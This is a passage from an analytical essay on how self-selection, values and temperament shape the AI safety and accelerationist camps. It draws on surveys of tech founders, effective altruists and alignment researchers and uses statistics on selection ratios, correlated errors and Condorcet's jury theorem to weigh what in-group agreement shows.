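If values help decide who becomes a founder, people should show some of the founders' outlook before they enter the industry. In March 2018 the researchers surveyed undergraduates at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other American university, and received answers from 158 computer science majors and 76 biology majors. They used biology majors as the comparison group because those students had been admitted to the same university and were also studying a science.

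Among the computer science majors, 57% chose to tax the wealthy without tight regulation, almost the same share as among founders, compared with 39% of the biology majors. The biology majors were close to Democrats with degrees in the general public (34%), so the computer science majors seem to be the unusual group. Because the samples were small, the true gap between the two majors could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 31 percentage points.

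We can turn these shares into a selection ratio if we assume that the students held their views before choosing a major. Among 2,000 students, half from each subject, 960 would hold both of the founders' views, and 570 of them (59%) would study computer science. Of the other 1,040, 430 (41%) would study it. Students with the founders' views would therefore be about 1.4 times as likely as other students to choose computer science over biology, which is a real but fairly weak selection effect.

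The assumption may be wrong, because the students had already chosen their majors when they answered. Marginal Revolution's *Does studying economics and business make students more conservative?* (2025) quotes the summary of a study by Yoav Goldstein and Matan Kolerman, who found that a student's field can change their politics, mainly through course content and how academics teach it. They estimate that if every student took economics or business, the ideological gap between people with and without a college education would shrink by about a third. Programming courses teach much less about markets than economics courses do, so they are less likely to have such an effect. But computer science students may take some economics, or pick up opinions from classmates who plan to start companies.

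Sex could also explain part of the gap. Computer science usually attracts more men than biology does, and men tend to favour free markets more than women do.

The students' answers also suggest that founders already believe by university that sellers may charge what people will pay, but become hostile to unions later, perhaps when they start to employ others. More than 90% of the computer science majors thought the price rises were fair, for florists and for Uber, just as founders did. Fewer biology majors approved, 81% for the florists and 72% for Uber. But only 26% of the computer science majors wanted unions in private companies to have less influence, compared with 76% of founders and 20% of the biology majors.

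On an overall 0-to-1 index of opposition to regulation, biology majors averaged 0.38, computer science majors 0.46 and founders 0.60. The difference between the two groups of students was therefore only about a third of the difference between biology majors and founders. The rest could come from which computer science students go on to start companies, from the experience of running one, or from having money at stake. Founders were also about twice the students' age, and their views at 20 are unknown.

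Even the third that was present early is evidence about who enters computer science, and both AI camps recruit from that field. If the field attracts people who trust markets, the safety camp should have plenty of them too.

### The politics of effective altruists and alignment researchers

In AE Studio's 2024 surveys, about 55% of alignment researchers and 80% of EAs called themselves progressive to some extent. Only four alignment researchers and two EAs called themselves conservative. Around 40% of the alignment researchers were neither progressive nor conservative, and many of them wrote in their own political labels.

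Party politics is a poor explanation for the split over AI, because alignment researchers lean left and so did founders in 2017, when 61% identified as Democrats and 14% as Republicans. Conservatives might be scarce because both communities recruit young graduates, who tend to be on the left. The community itself could also put conservatives off. AE Studio worries that the imbalance could cause the same problems as it has in universities, especially as more of the communities' work aims to influence policy.

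Moral values could divide the camps even if party affiliation doesn't. AE Studio used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, the idea that people's moral judgements rest on a few separate concerns. This version gives three scores. *Traditionalism* covers loyalty, social stability and respect for authority. *Compassion* covers fairness and care for vulnerable people. *Liberty* covers personal freedom, resistance to government control and the right to keep one's wealth, so it is the closest of the three to what Broockman and colleagues measured in founders.

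Alignment researchers and EAs both scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, with EAs significantly higher on compassion. Their liberty scores varied widely around the middle of the scale. Alignment researchers leaned slightly towards liberty and EAs slightly away from it, a difference AE Studio reports as highly significant.

The published numbers for liberty are not quite consistent, however. AE Studio's statistical test pairs each member of one group with each member of the other and counts how often the first person scores higher, with a tie counting as half. With 250 EAs and 125 alignment researchers, there are 31,250 pairs. The count for liberty was 16,035, or 51%, about what one would expect if the groups were the same. The difference could be significant if the test left out some of the EAs. With only 200 EAs, the count would be 64% of the pairs, a moderate gap. The result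 for compassion is more reliable, because EAs would score higher in about 73% of the pairs with the full samples and 67% with 200 EAs.

If the liberty gap is real, it may partly reflect the higher share of men among the alignment researchers. Either way, the safety camp's technical researchers are not, as a group, fond of government control. Many of them cared about liberty and still supported a pause in AI development, although liberty scores did help predict who supported one.

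Founders and alignment researchers answered different questions, so their scores can't be compared directly. The results could mean that both groups have similar, mildly pro-market views and disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is, or that founders are much more hostile to government than alignment researchers are.

### Have founders moved to the right?

By 2024 some of the technology industry's best-known figures had switched to Trump, although we would expect lifelong values to produce fairly stable politics. The New York Review of Books gives the example of the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said in 2016 that he would "absolutely" remove someone from his board for donating to Trump, but sat next to Trump at a fundraiser in June 2024.

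Switching parties is weak evidence that a founder's values have changed. In the 2017 survey, 78% of founders wanted to tax the wealthy for social programmes and 79% opposed tight regulation, so most would choose Democrats if they voted only on redistribution and Republicans if they voted only on regulation. A founder who holds both views could switch parties without changing either if regulation became the more pressing issue.

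Regulation did become more pressing. *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (Malhotra, 2023) contrasts the Obama administration, which was fairly lax with the industry, with the Biden administration, which took Google to court over its market power. *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, a critical account from the Transnational Institute, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen on a White House meeting. He said officials planned to pick two or three big technology firms and regulate them for national security, even if that meant classifying AI research. By his account, he and his colleagues decided in the car park to support Trump. A long-standing dislike of regulation would explain that decision without any change in their values.

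Malhotra suspects that founders' opinions have changed on other subjects too, but he says he has no survey evidence of a wider shift. Many prominent founders objected to COVID lockdowns, to some racial equity efforts after 2020, and to limits on free speech. If founders who supported redistribution and immigration in 2017 have since turned against both, that would be much stronger evidence than a vote for Trump that their values have not lasted.

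Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right* (July 2024) lists seven pressures on the industry, including taxes and regulation, competition lawsuits, the Biden administration's hostility to cryptocurrency, and resentment of critical press coverage. Several of these concern money rather than values. The essay adds that Trump was then the favourite to win, which gave business people a reason to support him whatever they believed.

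It is also unclear how many people moved. The evidence depends heavily on whom one counts:

- **The very rich.** FlowingData (2025) quotes a *Washington Post* analysis of donations by the 100 wealthiest Americans, which found that many technology billionaires backed Republicans in 2024.
- **Employees.** According to Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics*, workers at Meta, Alphabet and Apple overwhelmingly supported Democratic candidates in 2024, while the heads of those companies stood near Trump at his inauguration.
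- **The whole sector.** About 80% of donations from the communications and electronics sector went to Democrats in the last election cycle, according to figures from the *Wall Street Journal* in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025).

The ordinary founders whom Broockman and colleagues surveyed don't fit neatly into any of these groups, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 survey. Polls organised by one side can't replace it. Quartz reports that 89% of respondents to a survey of "VCs for Kamala" members strongly agreed that a handful of billionaires can't represent the industry's views, but these investors had already signed a pledge to support Kamala Harris, so they were likely to agree. Noahpinion similarly warns that anyone whose friends in technology are mostly Trump supporters is probably seeing a selection effect.

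Some of the apparent movement may be conservatives becoming more visible. Anna Massoglia of OpenSecrets, which tracks political donations, told CBS News in 2024 that a conservative faction was becoming more active and that the big companies' traditionally Democratic figures weren't changing sides. Andreessen had backed the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012.

Different people may also be starting companies. According to research described in ProMarket, American corporate leaders have moved to the left over time, partly because companies began to draw them from different places and from a more diverse population. Founders could similarly move to the right if more conservatives started companies.

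By 2026 AI regulation was dividing donors within a single party. In a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress that June, groups on the safety side spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who favoured AI regulation, according to Fortune (2026). Leading the Future, a fund that opposes most such regulation, spent $8 million against him. A third candidate won and then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, so neither side got everything it wanted.

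### What manifestos can and cannot replace

The founders surveyed in 2017 are only a proxy for accelerationists, because the survey took place five years before e/acc had a name. AE Studio recruited only EAs and alignment researchers. People who describe the accelerationists' outlook therefore rely heavily on manifestos, interviews and the donations of a few wealthy supporters.

These sources are useful for some purposes. They show what a newcomer would have read, such as the e/acc founders' argument that regulators understand too little of a complex system to steer it, which might appeal to someone who already trusts markets. Dated statements can also show whether a leader's position changed. If a manifesto rejects nearly all regulation, its author's position is clear without a questionnaire.

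A manifesto can't show how many followers agree with it. Malhotra warns that reading an industry's leading thinkers produces "a host of arcane and idiosyncratic ideologies" that may have little to do with practical politics. A reader of Malhotra's article objected that the most vocal investors and executives were generally radical libertarians or on the far right. That could be true even though most founders reject libertarianism. If the 23.5% of founders who agreed with the libertarian statement were five times as likely as the rest to publish political essays, they would write about 60% of them.

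The same could be true of e/acc, whose quieter followers might support redistribution, as most founders did.

Manifestos are also a poor guide to temperament. People write them to persuade, so a fearless tone could be a matter of style. There is no comparable set of manifestos by people who read about e/acc and lost interest.

Readers also can't easily tell principle from self-interest in an investor's public statements. Andreessen's story about the White House is equally consistent with a lifelong dislike of regulation and an investor's fear for AI start-ups. Broockman and colleagues could begin to separate such motives in founders because they also asked about flowers, a business in which tech founders have no obvious stake.

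## Do these traits predict what people think about AI?

A trait that affects who joins a camp changes the camp's average opinion about AI only if the trait is also correlated with opinions about AI. If left-handed people were twice as likely as others to join the AI safety community, the community would have unusually many left-handed members, but that wouldn't make it more worried about AI.

Some of the stereotypical traits correlate with opinions about AI. People who like taking risks are more supportive of AI development, and anxious people tend to be slightly less supportive. But the correlations are mostly below 0.3, and the groups differ only modestly in these traits. Together, these small correlations and differences would produce a much smaller gap in opinion than the one between the camps.

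### Risk-taking and support for AI

The best evidence on willingness to take risks comes from *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026), which describes an automated survey of American adults. Since April 2024 the survey has recruited 11 people a day and asked how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." Jones scores the answers from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Respondents also rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered.

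Each extra point of willingness to take risks was associated with 0.203 points more support for AI development on a seven-point scale (95% CI 0.189 to 0.218). Someone who answered 8 on the risk question would therefore be about 1.2 points more supportive, on average, than someone who answered 2. Even people who were not at all willing to take risks were roughly neutral.

Jones measured the slope precisely, as the narrow interval shows, but individuals still vary a lot around it. The interval and the sample size imply a correlation of about 0.28, so risk willingness accounts for about 8% of the variation in support. About 59% of people who are more willing to take risks than average would also be more supportive than average.

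Men were more supportive than women (1.34 against 0.67), and men also tend to report more appetite for risk, but sex explains little of the correlation. If men are 0.3 standard deviations bolder than women, sex would account for only about 0.03 of the 0.28.

Jones estimates that support also changed during the survey, rising until April 2025 and then falling by about 0.98 points a year. That yearly fall is about as large as the difference in support between two people five points apart in risk willingness. Americans can't have become that much less willing to take risks in a year, so something other than temperament must have changed their minds.

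### Anxiety and the rest of the Big Five

The "doomer" stereotype is about anxiety, which is less closely linked to attitudes to AI. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, gave 298 Americans a 44-item Big Five test and asked them to rate twelve statements about AI. The researchers expected neurotic people to have more negative attitudes, but the correlation was only −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

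Agreeable people liked AI more, and people prone to believing conspiracy theories liked it less (−0.22). Stein and colleagues suggest that trust explains both results, since most people can't inspect an AI system and have to rely on the intentions of whoever built it. Jones similarly found that people who thought most others can be trusted were slightly more supportive of AI, by about 0.2 points, than people who thought one can't be too careful.

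Research from other countries shows how much these patterns vary. *GAAIS-J* tested a Japanese version of a questionnaire with separate scales for positive and negative attitudes to AI. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* used positive and negative scales with 253 students in China. The correlations with favourable attitudes were:

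| | Stein and colleagues (US) | *GAAIS-J* (Japan) | Medical students (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.07 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.03 |

Agreeableness and openness are fairly consistently linked to liking AI, while conscientiousness is linked to liking it in some studies and disliking it in others. On scales of negative attitudes toward AI, more neurotic people scored higher in Japan (0.14) but lower in China (−0.26). The difference may only be due to scoring, because some researchers reverse the negative items so that a high score means a less negative attitude. If the researchers in China did that, the more neurotic students there had more negative attitudes, as in Japan.

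Two other studies support a link with anxiety. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, by Guingrich and Graziano, found that less neurotic and less lonely Americans viewed AI's large-scale impact more favourably. Liebherr and Ali's research, described in PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence*, found that people prone to worry saw AI more negatively in both a British and an Arab sample. A correlation of 0.2 between anxiety and worry about AI is therefore plausible, but at the high end of what researchers have found.

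### Politics and faith in technology

A person's general view of technology predicts their opinion of AI better than most other attitudes do. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the World Values Survey, which asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 who chose one or the other, 57% said it was good. The strongest predictor of their answer was whether they thought science and technology make the world better.

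This sounds like the accelerationists' outlook, but the two questions are nearly the same, because someone who thinks technology improves the world has already partly answered the question about AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a survey of 1,330 Americans, has the same problem. Concern about AI depended partly on whether people preferred unrestricted innovation or thought developers should first show that a new technology is safe. That preference may well come before any opinion about AI, but it is close to the policy dispute between the camps and doesn't explain why people take a side.

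Broader values predicted much less. Flanders and Nungsari sorted their respondents into eleven groups with similar values and social positions, without using their answers about AI. The share who thought AI was good ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups. Even if half of all respondents had been in the most favourable group and half in the least, group membership would have explained less than 2% of the variation in whether people thought AI was good. Some values were also linked to opposite opinions of AI in different groups. Secular reasoning went with a better opinion of AI among secular, moderate people, but possibly with a worse one among people who trusted institutions and joined civic groups.

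Left–right politics also seems to matter little. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between packages of AI regulation, and ideology did not strongly predict their choices. People who saw AI as a risk put much more weight on safety than those who saw it as an opportunity. In *Study Report*, Travis M. tried to predict how concerned 403 Americans were about AI from twelve characteristics, including sex, income, religiosity and three measures of conservatism. Together these explained 8% of the variation, or about 5% after a standard correction for the number of predictors. None of the political measures had a significant effect.

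Party can predict support for AI, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to lasting values. In Jones's survey, Republicans became more supportive of AI than Democrats in December 2024, the month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. That shift was probably too quick to come from a change in values such as trust in markets. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party is in power.

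### Disliking AI and fearing catastrophe

Most of these studies measured general attitudes to AI, but the two camps disagree mainly about catastrophe. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators may want AI development to stop but find talk of extinction absurd, while an alignment researcher may use AI all day and think it could kill everyone. Jones's respondents also gave more mundane reasons for their answers, and mentions of water and electricity became much more common over time.

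Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total and found that participants were much more concerned about AI's present-day risks than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Guingrich and Graziano likewise found that most Americans disagreed with extreme statements about AI taking over.

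The two kinds of worry go together. Travis M. asked about 16 concerns, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything), and found an average correlation of 0.48 between them. A single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation. If anxiety correlated at 0.2 with this general concern and affected worry about superintelligence only through it, anxiety's correlation with that worry would be about 0.14.

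Beliefs about catastrophe may be more closely tied to some outlooks than to anxiety. UC Irvine describes a study of beliefs about the end of the world. People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw more danger in several global risks, including technological ones, and were readier to support extreme action. People who thought God controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. These results weren't specific to AI, but they suggest a general belief in a coming disaster could attract even temperamentally calm people to the safety camp.

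Knowledge of the arguments predicts opinions about as well as personality does. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts rated their familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Experts more familiar with the idea tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). The experts also reported whether they knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI on tasks too difficult for people to check unaided. Among those who did, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others. As in Gates's interviews, it is unclear whether the knowledge or the sympathy for the arguments came first.

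### Traits and opinions among effective altruists

The 2018 EA Survey asked people how much priority several causes should get. The researchers averaged each person's ratings for AI risk, other existential risks, pandemics and nuclear security, then subtracted the average for global poverty and mental health. A high score meant the person favoured long-term causes.

Personality had only weak links with this score. The clearest link was with perspective-taking, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else. People who scored lower on this trait favoured long-term causes slightly more, even after the researchers took age and sex into account. Neuroticism had no reliable link with the score. With about 1,500 respondents, a correlation of 0.1 would probably have been statistically significant, so any link between anxiety and favouring long-term causes was likely very weak. Range restriction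 and the very short personality test may each have hidden a stronger link in the wider population.

A member of the community later reanalysed the same data. For each of 11 causes, they compared five traits between people who called it the top priority and people who thought it should get no resources. Ten of the 55 comparisons were significant at the 5% level (using t-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain). For example, people who put climate change first were more conscientious than those who would give it nothing, and people who put animal welfare first were less emotionally stable. The analyst had predicted that people who put AI safety first would be more open, but the data did not support this.

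Readers raised three objections:

- **Extreme groups.** Few people chose either the highest or the lowest rating, and those who did may be unusual in other ways. The comparison also ignores everyone in between. When a researcher who worked on the survey used the whole range of ratings, the results were mostly null.
- **Sex differences.** Women in the survey were much more supportive of work on climate change, and women tend to score higher on conscientiousness. This could have produced the climate result even if conscientious people had no special interest in the climate.
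- **Multiple tests.** With 55 tests at the 5% level, one would expect two or three significant results by luck alone.

Ten significant results is well above the two or three expected by chance. One reader calculated that, if the tests were independent, chance would produce ten or more only about 0.04% of the time. But the tests weren't independent, because the same people could appear in several comparisons and the traits are correlated. The excess also doesn't show which differences are real. The smallest p-value was 0.009, while the strictest common correction for 55 tests requires one below 0.0009. A reader suggested a gentler correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, but none of the ten results would pass that at the usual 5% level either. So personality may be somewhat connected to people's preferred causes, but this analysis can't show which traits matter, and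 it offers no good evidence about AI.

### What AE Studio's classifier can show

AE Studio tried to predict alignment researchers' opinions from their personality and moral values. It used a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, each of which sorts people with a series of questions such as whether their liberty score is above 3. The program predicted opinions on a range of alignment topics better than chance. Liberty was the most useful score for predicting support for pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

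People who dislike government control would plausibly have distinctive views on a pause, since governments would probably have to enforce it. But a random forest's ranking of its predictors shows only how much each one improved the predictions, not the direction of the relationship. Researchers who valued liberty may have been less likely to support a pause, or the relationship may have been more complicated.

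"Better than chance" is also a weak standard. If coin-flipping would correctly sort half of 125 people into supporters and non-supporters, a program that got 60% right would be significantly better than chance but still wrong about 50 people. More than 60% of the researchers supported a pause, so guessing "supports" every time, without considering personality, would do at least as well.

Small samples make the details unreliable too. AE Studio reports a correlation of 0.19 between preferring smaller, sooner rewards to larger, later ones and thinking theoretical alignment research is promising. With 125 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.02 to 0.35. The ranking of predictors is probably just as uncertain, and one trait will rank first even if none matters much. The classifier result is a reason to test liberty in a larger sample, preferably one that includes accelerationists.

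### From a trait gap to an opinion gap

We can now estimate how much selection on a trait would change a camp's average opinion. Measure both the trait and the opinion in standard deviations from the average of the pool, and suppose the relationship between them is a straight line. People who score x on the trait will then have an average opinion of r × x, where r is the correlation. If a camp selects people only through this trait, and its members average d, their average opinion will be:

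opinion gap = d × r

Male effective altruists were 0.39 standard deviations calmer than other men. If anxiety and worry about AI correlate at 0.2, their calmness would make them 0.39 × 0.2 = 0.08 standard deviations less worried about AI. If half of other men were worried about AI, about 47% of male effective altruists would be.

Several traits could add up to a larger gap. For two unrelated traits, the opinion gap is d₁r₁ + d₂r₂. Its upper limit depends on two quantities:

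- **D** is the overall distance between the groups' average personalities. For two unrelated traits, D = √(d₁² + d₂²).
- **R** is the correlation between people's opinions and the best prediction that a weighted sum of their traits can give. R² is the share of the variation in opinion that the traits explain. For two unrelated traits, R = √(r₁² + r₂²).

Multiplying out the brackets confirms that:

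(d₁r₁ + d₂r₂)² + (d₁r₂ − d₂r₁)² = (d₁² + d₂²)(r₁² + r₂²) = D² × R²

The second square on the left can't be negative, so the first is at most D² × R², and the opinion gap is at most R × D. The gap reaches this limit only when the trait gaps are proportional to the traits' correlations with opinion. For example, if the trait gaps are 0.6 and 0.3 and the correlations are 0.1 and 0.2, the opinion gap is 0.12, while the limit is 0.15.

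The same limit applies to any number of traits, including correlated ones. If anxiety and conscientiousness are correlated, for example, we can replace conscientiousness with the part of it that anxiety doesn't predict. That part is uncorrelated with anxiety, so the proof works as before, and D no longer counts the overlap between the traits twice.

The table applies these formulas to the available figures. The first two rows compare male effective altruists with other men. The two groups differed in anxiety and, among men in their twenties, in conscientiousness (d = 0.18). The last two rows assume large trait gaps between the safety camp and accelerationists, because no survey has measured those gaps.

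| | Trait gap | Link with opinion | Opinion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety alone | d = 0.39 | r = 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Anxiety and conscientiousness | D = 0.43 | R = 0.28 | At most 0.12 |
| A large gap in risk willingness | d = 0.8 | r = 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Large gaps in three unrelated traits | D = 1.39 | R = 0.47 | At most 0.65 |

The R of 0.28 in the second row comes from the study by Stein and colleagues, in which Big Five scores explained 8% of the variation in attitudes beyond what age and sex explained. The last row is a deliberately high estimate. It adds the 14% that the study's full set of predictors explained, including age and conspiracy beliefs, to the 8% that risk willingness explained in Jones's survey, as if the two didn't overlap. It also assumes that the camps differ in exactly the ways that matter most for opinion.

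The real difference between the camps is much larger. More than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown. Nobody has asked accelerationists the same question, but if 5% of them agreed, and opinions within each camp followed a bell curve, the camps would be about 1.9 standard deviations apart, or about 1.5 if 10% agreed. The safety camp may be almost as far from AI researchers in general. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of AI researchers were most worried about existential risk.

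A large gap in risk willingness would therefore account for roughly an eighth of the difference between the camps, and less than half even in the generous case. These fractions could be too low. Self-reported traits are noisy, which weakens correlations. If 30% of the variation in people's answers about risk is noise, the true contribution would be about 0.32 instead of 0.22. Opinions probably also vary less within each camp than among the public. If they vary 70% as much, a gap of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.3 on the public's scale. With both corrections, risk willingness would account for about a quarter of the gap.

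The link between temperament and opinion might also be stronger among people who have thought hard about AI than among the public, who have mostly been asked about AI in general.

A single event can shift opinions as much as a large difference in temperament does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of 89 people who had chosen to attend a lecture event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the risk rose 6.4 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. If such estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, people who differ greatly in their willingness to take risks would differ by about 5.6 points on average. The attendees answered right after the event, so some of the effect may have worn off.

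Most of the gap between the camps must therefore have other sources. People may join a camp because they already share its beliefs, or they may change after they join. Financial interests or traits that nobody has measured may also contribute.

A small difference in average views can still noticeably change how many people hold extreme ones. If a group is on average 0.22 standard deviations more supportive of AI than the public, about 3.8% of its members are at least two standard deviations above the public's average, compared with 2.3% of the public. Boldness could therefore make fervent accelerationists about 65% more common in a group while barely changing its typical member's views.

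## What agreement inside a self-selected group shows

Differences in temperament seem to explain only a small part of the gap in opinion between the camps, but nearly all of it could arise because people choose a camp based on what they already believe. Few people would give up a career to prevent an AI catastrophe unless they already thought one was fairly likely, so most of the AI safety camp would believe in the danger even if hardly anyone else who heard the arguments did. Likewise, people who expect faster progress to kill them are unlikely to become accelerationists.

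If 85% of a camp agrees, that figure is a poor guide to the share of everyone who considered the question who would also agree.

### From the pool to the camp

The arithmetic is simplest with odds, which are the number of believers divided by the number of non-believers. If 10% of people believe something, the odds are 10/90, or 1/9.

Let p be the share of the pool who came to believe that AI is seriously dangerous. Suppose each believer joins the camp with probability a, and each non-believer with probability b. The camp will contain believers and non-believers in the proportion pa to (1 − p)b, so:

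odds in the camp = (a / b) × odds in the pool

The selection ratio, a / b, is the share of convinced people who join the camp divided by the share of unconvinced people who join. Suppose 10,000 people hear the arguments and 1,000 (10%) are convinced of the danger. If 25% of the convinced and 0.5% of the others join, the ratio is 50. The camp will have 250 convinced members and 45 unconvinced ones, so about 85% of its members will believe in the danger.

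Now suppose the arguments convince 3,600 people (36%), but only 5% of those join, along with 0.5% of the others. The ratio is 10, and the camp will have 180 believers and 32 non-believers, which is 85% again. Someone who knew only the camp's level of agreement couldn't tell these two pools apart, and many others would fit just as well:

| Selection ratio | Share of the pool who believe, if 85% of the camp does |
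|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 200 | 3% |

Several modest filters in a row can produce a ratio of 50. If believers are 2.7 times as likely as non-believers to complete each of four steps, the overall ratio is 2.7⁴, or about 53. The steps might be finishing a book about AI risk, going on to a discussion group, applying for a job, and staying in it.

Agreement is more informative when the camp includes much of the pool. If the camp contains a share m of the pool, and a share c of its members hold the belief, then at least mc of the pool holds it, and at most 1 − m(1 − c) does, since everyone outside the camp might hold it too. If half the pool is in the camp and 85% of members agree, between 42.5% and 92.5% of the pool holds the belief. But the 295 members in the first example are only about 3% of their pool, so an outsider who didn't know the ratio could only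 place the share between 2.5% and 99.6%.

Selection can also divide people who disagree into two camps, each confident in its own view. Suppose 30% of people who hear the arguments believe in the danger. Suppose also that believers are 50 times as likely as non-believers to join the safety camp, and non-believers are 50 times as likely as believers to join the accelerationists. Then about 96% of the safety camp will believe in the danger, compared with fewer than 1% of the accelerationists. Members of both camps could truthfully report that nearly everyone they know who has thought hard about AI agrees with them.

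### How much one more believer adds

A believer's opinion is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to believe in the danger when it is real. Suppose the arguments would convince 60% of the pool if AI really were dangerous, and 40% if it weren't. If a person picked at random from the pool turns out to be a believer, an outsider should multiply their own odds that AI is dangerous by 60/40, or 1.5. If ten people picked at random all turn out to be believers, and each judged independently, the outsider should multiply those odds by about 58.

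If a camp had a selection ratio of 50, then 98.7% of its members would believe in the danger if it were real, and 97.1% would if it weren't. Meeting one believer therefore multiplies an outsider's odds that the danger is real by only 1.016. Meeting ten multiplies them by about 1.2, because the outsider would have expected to meet ten believers either way.

Members who don't believe in the danger are more informative. They would make up 1.3% of the camp if the danger were real and 2.9% if it weren't, so meeting one should cut the odds that it is real by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.5 for a non-believer from the pool. These numbers depend on knowing the ratio, which nobody does for either camp, but in general a doubter inside a camp deserves more attention than one more person who agrees.

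### Shared error

Even an unselected group can be less informative than its size suggests, because its members may make the same mistakes. Suppose n people each estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, with errors that average zero and have variance σ². If the errors are independent, the error of the average estimate has variance σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

Now suppose that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² from the individuals plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

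σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

A group of k independent people would do equally well if σ²/k came to the same amount, which means:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 100 people correlate at 0.1, they count as 100/10.9, or about 9 independent people. With the same correlation, 1,100 people, roughly the number who worked full time in AI safety in 2025, count as only 9.9. No group can count as more than 1 divided by the correlation, which is 10 here. If the correlation were 0.01, 100 people would count as about 50.

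Agreement among people is suspect only if their errors are correlated. A hundred good thermometers in one room agree because they are measuring the same temperature. If they had all come from a factory that printed the scale two degrees too high, they would agree on the wrong temperature.

Nobody has measured ρ for either camp, and it would be hard to do before anyone knows how dangerous AI is. But there are two reasons to think it isn't tiny. Ahmed found that recruits to AI safety read the same handful of books, so a mistake in one of those books could spread to most recruits. Some members also rely on each other's judgement. When one effective altruist asked people in the field why they worried about AI, many soon mentioned how many smart people were worried. Someone who worries for that reason adds no new evidence, so counting them as another worried smart person counts the same evidence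 twice.

People from a different community add more evidence than additional people from the same one. Suppose 50 people come from one community and 50 from another, with error correlations of 0.1 within each community and none between them. Each group provides as much evidence as about 8.5 people with independent errors, so together they count as about 17, almost twice as many as 100 people from the same community.

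The formula assumes that errors average zero, which may not be true of a self-selected group. If a camp mostly attracts people who overestimate the danger, its average estimate will be too high however many members it has. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* used more than two million poll replies to predict that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt in the presidential election, but Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had found its respondents largely through lists of car owners and telephone subscribers, and people who disliked Roosevelt were probably keener to reply.

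### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority. Suppose each member of a jury has a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict, independently of the others. With three jurors, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which adds up to 64.8%. With 101 jurors, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the jury grows.

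It would be tempting to apply this to a camp of a thousand intelligent people. But if shared errors make 101 jurors worth about nine, the majority is right only about 73% of the time. (This is a rough comparison, since the formula for k applies to averages and not to votes.)

The theorem also implies that when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. If each juror has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of a 101-person jury will be wrong about 98% of the time. On many questions, people can check from experience whether they do better than chance, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting whether a new kind of intelligence will destroy its makers.

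Condorcet's jurors also don't choose themselves. If people could volunteer for a murder trial because they already thought the defendant was guilty, the court would learn almost nothing from their verdict, even with a thousand jurors.

### Beliefs with an irrelevant cause

This problem is more personal for members of a camp. A safety researcher might realise that with a calmer temperament, or different friends at university, they would now be an accelerationist, and wonder whether that should make them less confident in their views.

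Philosophers call such causes irrelevant influences. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines one as a factor that has influenced a person's belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Her main example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. The example concerns the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true by definition ("bachelors are unmarried") from those that depend on facts about the world. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction and those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted it, and he was disturbed to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

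Some philosophers think he needn't have worried. Ronald Dworkin argued that someone with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova objects that this would excuse too much. On Dworkin's view, a person who learned that a hypnotist had made them believe Portland was the capital of Maine could ignore the discovery, as long as they still felt they had good reasons for the belief.

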